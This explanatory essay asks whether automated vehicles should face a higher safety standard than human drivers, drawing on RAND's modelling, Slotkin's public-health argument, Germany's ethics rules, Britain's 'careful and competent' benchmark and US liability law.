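People whose mistakes could do more harm have to prove more. The table compares what people and the makers of machines must do before they start. The driving test is British and the other rules are American.

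| Work | A person | The maker of a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Pass a theory test and a 40-minute road test | Test for 50,000 miles with a driver and 50,000 without one, and prepare a safety case (California) |
| Flying airliners | Log 1,500 hours in most cases, then pass repeated checks | Show that each catastrophic failure condition should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and check the software in stages |
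| Medicine | Complete four years of medical school and usually at least three years of supervised practice | Often, show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market |

Machines don't always face the higher standard. The makers of medical software often have to prove less than a doctor does, partly because their programs do one narrow task and a doctor usually checks the result. IDx-DR, which works without a doctor checking its result, needed a study of 900 patients.

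### Why a short test works for people

A driving examiner sees a learner handle only a few situations and relies on what people have in common to judge the rest. A learner who gives way to a cyclist will almost certainly recognize a child on a scooter, even if no scooter appears during the test. We can't assume the same of software. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a driverless taxi that was following a bus with a joint in the middle. It tracked the front half of the bus, ignored the back half and drove into it. Examiners don't test learners for this mistake because they can assume that people know the back half is there.

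People also make most of their mistakes independently, while every copy of a program can have the same fault. Someone who drives 13,500 miles a year for 60 years covers about 800,000 miles. Waymo's fleet drives that far in a day and a half, so approving a bad system can do far more harm than licensing a bad driver.

A reckless driver risks losing their license, going to prison, or being hurt in a crash. These risks can't deter software, but fines and recalls can deter the company that writes it.

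Another reason the driving test is short is that people need to drive. They become good drivers mainly by driving, and many can't get to work without a car, so society tolerates beginners' higher crash rates. A developer of automated cars needs that tolerance less, because it can keep a trained driver in the car while the system improves.

A "higher standard" can mean that the machine must be safer than people, or that its maker must provide stronger evidence. The differences between people and machines are good reasons to ask for stronger evidence, but they don't show that a car must be four or five times as safe as people, the level respondents in China and South Korea wanted.

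A better reason to expect more of driverless taxis is that, as Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* points out, we already expect more of people who drive buses, trucks and taxis than of ordinary motorists. By that professional standard, braking quickly wouldn't excuse a car that hit a child near a school if it should have been going slower. This argument supports using a very good human driver as the benchmark, but it doesn't support requiring near-perfection.

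### What waiting could cost

People keep crashing while regulators wait for safer automated cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many lives would be saved by allowing automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting saved no additional lives over the long term in any scenario they modeled, and in the worst case it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

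In *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), RAND describes two of the 500 futures it examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and drive 80% of all miles after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars go on sale in 2040 and drive 80% of all miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

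A small version of the model shows where such totals come from. In each period,

lives saved = deaths if people did all the driving × automated cars' share of miles × reduction in deaths per mile.

Suppose there would be 400,000 road deaths per decade if people did all the driving. The shares and reductions in this table are invented.

| Decade | Early release: share of miles, reduction in deaths | Lives saved | Late release: share of miles, reduction in deaths | Lives saved |
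|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 10% | 4,000 | None on the road | 0 |
| 2 | 30%, 50% | 60,000 | None on the road | 0 |
| 3 | 60%, 90% | 216,000 | 20%, 90% | 72,000 |
| 4 | 80%, 90% | 288,000 | 50%, 90% | 180,000 |
| Total | | 568,000 | | 252,000 |

Early release saves only 4,000 lives in the first decade, when the cars are barely better than people. Nearly all of its benefit comes later, because by then the cars have improved through use and more people have switched to them.

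If the first cars were instead 10% more dangerous than human drivers, early release would cause 4,000 additional deaths in the first decade and still save 560,000 lives overall. The same reasoning could justify releasing cars that kill more people at first. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object that this would put today's road users at extra risk for the sake of future ones, and that the promised benefits might never arrive.

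The case for early release also depends on whether cars need wide use to improve. Suppose a developer could make its cars 90% safer within ten years using only a test fleet, and people then switched quickly, with the cars driving 20%, 60% and 80% of miles in the next three decades. Waiting would save 576,000 lives, about the same as early release. Kalra and Groves also found that waiting could do about as well if cars improved rapidly without wide deployment, but they thought such improvement implausible.

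Waymo's record makes it more plausible that automated cars can become much safer than human drivers without a mass-market fleet. After 7.1 million driverless miles, a tiny fraction of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year, its cars had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That figure covers injuries in a few cities, not deaths nationwide. Kalra and Groves (2017) state in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that their model calculates what would follow from the user's assumptions and doesn't predict how fast cars will improve.

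A 10% rule would also be almost impossible to enforce. By the formula in Kalra's earlier study with Paddock, it would take about 50 billion miles of driving to show a 10% reduction in deaths. A regulator applying the rule would in practice approve cars that might be slightly better or slightly worse than people. A requirement for a large advantage would be much easier to check. Showing an 80% reduction would take about 578 million miles by the exact Poisson calculation, which is used here because the formula is unreliable for a reduction of that size.

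Kalra and Groves did not insist on 10% either. Their report, quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), concludes that a "middle ground" may save the most lives, because the public may not tolerate a car that is only just better than average. Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, at the time. RAND says that this had no influence on the work.

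### Slotkin's public-health argument

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon at the Pennsylvania health system Geisinger, thinks the evidence for Waymo's cars is already strong enough to act on. In *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (2026), he argues that people expect machines to be flawless but accept deaths caused by human drivers, and that this double standard causes deaths by delaying safer cars.

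His example is the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. Videos of stopped Waymo cars spread widely, though the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections without a crash. He writes that about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers, and those deaths did not make the news. The federal estimate for 2025 works out to about 100 a day. If the safety results hold as fleets grow, he thinks the benefit could rival that of seat belts or the decline in smoking. In the NHPR interview *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he said that if road deaths were a disease, "we would have declared war".

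In May 2026, Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol organized an open letter that 18 other clinicians initially signed, according to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026). They asked states and cities to remove unwarranted barriers to driverless cars and called for standard federal safety reports from every company. Slotkin says neither he nor Topol is paid for this work or has a financial interest in a driverless car company.

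The comparison with disease is useful because it counts delay as a harm. If driverless cars replaced one in ten miles driven in the United States and halved the death rate on those miles, they would save about 1,800 lives a year. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, adds that taxi fleets could improve safety even more than privately owned automated cars, because the cars in fleets are likely to stay newer.

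Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles a year, and at the national rate of traffic deaths, about two people would die over that distance. Holding back a fleet of this size for a year would therefore cause few deaths directly. It would cause more if it also delayed the much bigger fleets that might follow.

Medicine also has strict rules about evidence. A drug company usually needs controlled trials for approval, but the doctors' letter relied on a comparison of crash records that Waymo's own employees made. The Insurance Institute's study partly checks that comparison, but it can't settle whether the cars reduce deaths. Regulators also approve a drug for particular uses, and Waymo's record covers only one company's cars on city streets.

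Slotkin's case for self-driving cars is stronger than his explanation for the public's resistance to them, which is that drivers overrate themselves. Shariff's experiment suggests that overconfidence isn't the main reason people demand so much of these cars.

### A crash that stops everything

Even if releasing automated cars early is expected to save lives, a shocking crash could turn the public against all of them. Kalra warned that a major backlash could halt the industry and so cause the greatest loss of life over time.

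Suppose that, in the small model, a crash leads to a ban after the first decade, and the cars return only in the fourth, when they drive 10% of miles and have 50% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Early release would then save 24,000 lives, compared with 252,000 for waiting. But early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of such a backlash was above about 58%.

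So far, a bad crash has mainly set back the company responsible. Cruise lost its permits and later its funding after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo kept growing. A crash that killed several people might affect the whole industry, especially if it involved Waymo, which has driven most of the driverless miles. That risk is a good reason to expand in stages and report failures honestly, but it does little to justify waiting until the cars are nearly perfect.

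### People who never agreed to the risk

Pedestrians who cross in front of a driverless taxi, unlike its passengers, haven't agreed to the risk it poses. But they never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, so their lack of consent can't by itself settle whether machines should face a higher standard. It matters more whether driverless cars raise or lower pedestrians' risk.

The Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report for Germany's transport minister, compares programming cars for unavoidable crashes to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and vaccination can still be in everyone's interest because it lowers everyone's risk. The same reasoning applies to approving the cars. Pedestrians have little reason to complain about a car that makes walking safer, but they have a strong reason to complain if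 it protects its passengers by putting pedestrians in more danger.

Waymo's cars do well on this test because they have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have over the same distance.

An automated system can be safer on average and still be more dangerous for a smaller group. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) describes a case in which deaths in vehicles fall but cyclist deaths rise, and argues that society might reject such a change even if it were an improvement overall. Koopman and Widen imagine a more extreme case, in which road deaths fall by half but every person harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus.

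Such a loss could barely change the total. Suppose road workers were the victims in 2% of the injury crashes in Waymo's benchmark, and its cars were twice as dangerous to them as human drivers are. Waymo's overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 78%. Publishing separate results for each group would help, but some groups are too small for a crash comparison, so regulators would have to test directly how the cars behave around them.

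Comparisons between places have the same problem. Of 74 driverless taxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district. It is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, so the count doesn't show whether the cars behaved worse there than elsewhere.

Good safety equipment can also hide bad driving by an automated system. Suppose automatic braking cuts a new car's crashes by 30%, and its automated driving system then raises them by 20%. The car would still crash 16% less than one without automatic braking, but it would be safer with the automated driving system switched off. Koopman and Widen call this a "risk subsidy". They cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more with it on than with it off, even though their cars were much safer than the average American vehicle.

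### Who answers and who profits

A court can hold a human driver responsible for running a red light. If software runs the light, the wrong person may get the blame. Koopman and Widen imagine police arresting someone who had turned on automated driving and fallen asleep in a reclined seat, as the manufacturer had told customers they could.

Companies can also try to limit their responsibility by contract. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* notes that Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible whenever FSD (Supervised) is on, and that Tesla's purchase agreement sends disputes to arbitration. Making the driver responsible is at least consistent with supervised automation, but a driverless taxi has no driver to hold responsible.

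Lawmakers can solve much of this problem before the cars arrive by specifying which company must pay. That could leave victims better off, because a large company is easier to find than a driver who flees and more able to pay than an uninsured driver.

Critics also object that companies profit from a risk that other people bear. In *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, Koopman doubts that investors would put more than $100 billion into the industry just to save lives at a loss. But bus companies and drug makers also profit from products that sometimes hurt people, and bystanders benefit too if the cars are safer.

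A company's profit motive is a reason to check its evidence and make it pay for the harm it causes, though the motive doesn't make its cars dangerous. Koopman accepts that a company may put profit ahead of further safety improvements once its cars meet the needs of everyone they affect. He also thinks it would be hard to justify holding back cars that were already 100 times safer than people until they were 1,000 times safer. He is concerned about cars that are about as safe as human drivers, because a small error in the evidence could hide the fact that they are worse.

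### Germany's positive balance of risks

The German commission, whose 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, drew up 20 rules. The second rule is that authorities should license an automated system only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". The third rule allows unavoidable risks to remain as long as that balance is positive.

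The commission went further in its sixth rule, saying that introducing such systems may be a moral duty if they can prevent harm. But it opposed forcing people to use them merely because they are safer.

The second rule sets a fairly low standard of evidence. A system has to promise less harm, so a regulator could rely on a forecast from simulations, test drives and design review, without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of driving. The rule requires no particular margin and doesn't specify whether "human driving" means the average driver or a careful one, so a car that was probably 10% safer than the average driver could pass.

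Other rules go further, requiring that cars pose as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users and that people who create the risks of traffic not sacrifice those who are not involved. Manufacturers must also monitor and improve their systems after selling them. To check compliance, a regulator would need separate results for different groups and continuing reports. According to Koopman and Widen, the German car industry has made the positive balance its main guide to acceptable safety, but this covers only part of what the commission asked for.

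### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024. It requires the government to write safety principles meant to ensure that automated vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads are safer with them than without them.

The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that British law already uses this benchmark to judge human driving. People and machines therefore face the same standard, but a court applies it to people after they have driven badly, while a machine has to meet it before it can drive without a person monitoring it.

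The government collected evidence in the summer of 2025 and published ten draft principles on June 17, 2026. The minister Simon Lightwood announced them in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on September 9, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that the government expects the full framework to be ready by late 2027.

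The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains why the draft sets a standard no higher than "careful and competent". Some respondents wanted a higher standard, but nobody had a measurable definition of one, and the department thought that demanding it would delay the safety benefits. In public workshops, people were more willing to accept "careful and competent" once they understood that this standard was higher than the average driver's.

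The department also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. Britain will at first have too few automated cars to test whether they meet such a target, some local police data are unreliable, and crash figures would be available only after the decision to approve a car.

Under the draft, the government would instead judge how a vehicle behaves, including whether it obeys traffic law, anticipates hazards, adapts to the weather and responds to emergency services. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped adapt its examiners' framework to automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping, and its benchmark is a driver good enough to start training as an examiner.

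The department reasons that if a vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated vehicles as a whole will reach that standard and make the roads safer. This relies on the same inference that makes a short test work for people, but an examiner who sees a machine handle 50 situations well can't assume that it will recognize the back half of a bus. The new UN rules should partly fill this gap because they also require a safety case, a review of the manufacturer's test methods and monitoring after release.

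The draft addresses two other weaknesses of average figures. It says that vehicles should avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. It also says that any comparison with people should use similar places and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a company couldn't pass just by outperforming drunk drivers. Without mileage figures for such drivers, companies will probably have to compare their cars with a model of a careful driver, as Waymo does in its collision studies.

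Britain would approve a vehicle based on a safety case and tests of its behavior, then later use crash statistics to check whether that judgment was right. The transport secretary must publish a report on the fleet's performance every year.

### Negligence for people and defects for machines

After a crash, American courts usually ask different questions about people and machines. A driver is negligent if they took less care than an ordinarily prudent person would have in the same situation. Breaking a traffic law without an excuse is often enough to prove negligence. A claim against the maker of a machine usually falls under product liability, and the injured person generally has to show the product was defective. For a design defect, that often means showing a safer design was possible at a reasonable cost.

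Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's arm. If a person had been driving, a video of the traffic light might settle the case. But to prove a design defect in the driverless car, the pedestrian might need experts to examine the software and explain how the company should have written it, which could cost more than the claim is worth. In practice, the machine would then face a lower standard than a person, even if the written law was stricter on machines.

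Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, would let courts treat the software as a "computer driver". A court would ask whether the car took at least as much care as an attentive, unimpaired person would have. The manufacturer would be responsible. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, add that this would keep liability decisions with the states, which already regulate human drivers, instead of shifting them to the federal government.

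Under this approach, an excellent safety record would be no defense in an individual case. As Koopman and Widen put it, someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". The relevant evidence would be what the car did in the seconds before the crash and what a careful person would have done. Statistics on millions of other trips might help a company show that its overall design was reasonable, but not that the car was right to run a particular red light.

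A human standard can also be too low for a machine. A court may not find a car negligent for failing to avoid a crash that no person could have avoided, even if the car has better sensors and faster reactions than a person. Product liability could still apply if a simple design change would have prevented the crash. Koopman and Widen therefore want to add negligence claims against computer drivers and keep product claims.

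The German commission preferred to apply ordinary product liability to automated driving, which it compared with airbags. If an airbag opens wrongly and kills someone, the death is still a wrong, but the commission would not hold the manufacturer liable if the company had done everything reasonable to reduce such risks. A company would need evidence of how it designed, tested and updated its system, as well as evidence about the crash.

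NHTSA also looks for defects. American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards and don't need the agency's approval before selling them, but NHTSA can later act on any defect that poses an unreasonable risk. It has not historically weighed that risk against the vehicle's overall safety, so a pattern of one dangerous behavior is enough evidence for a recall, even if the car is safer than people on average. Tesla, for example, had to recall cars whose software could roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph.
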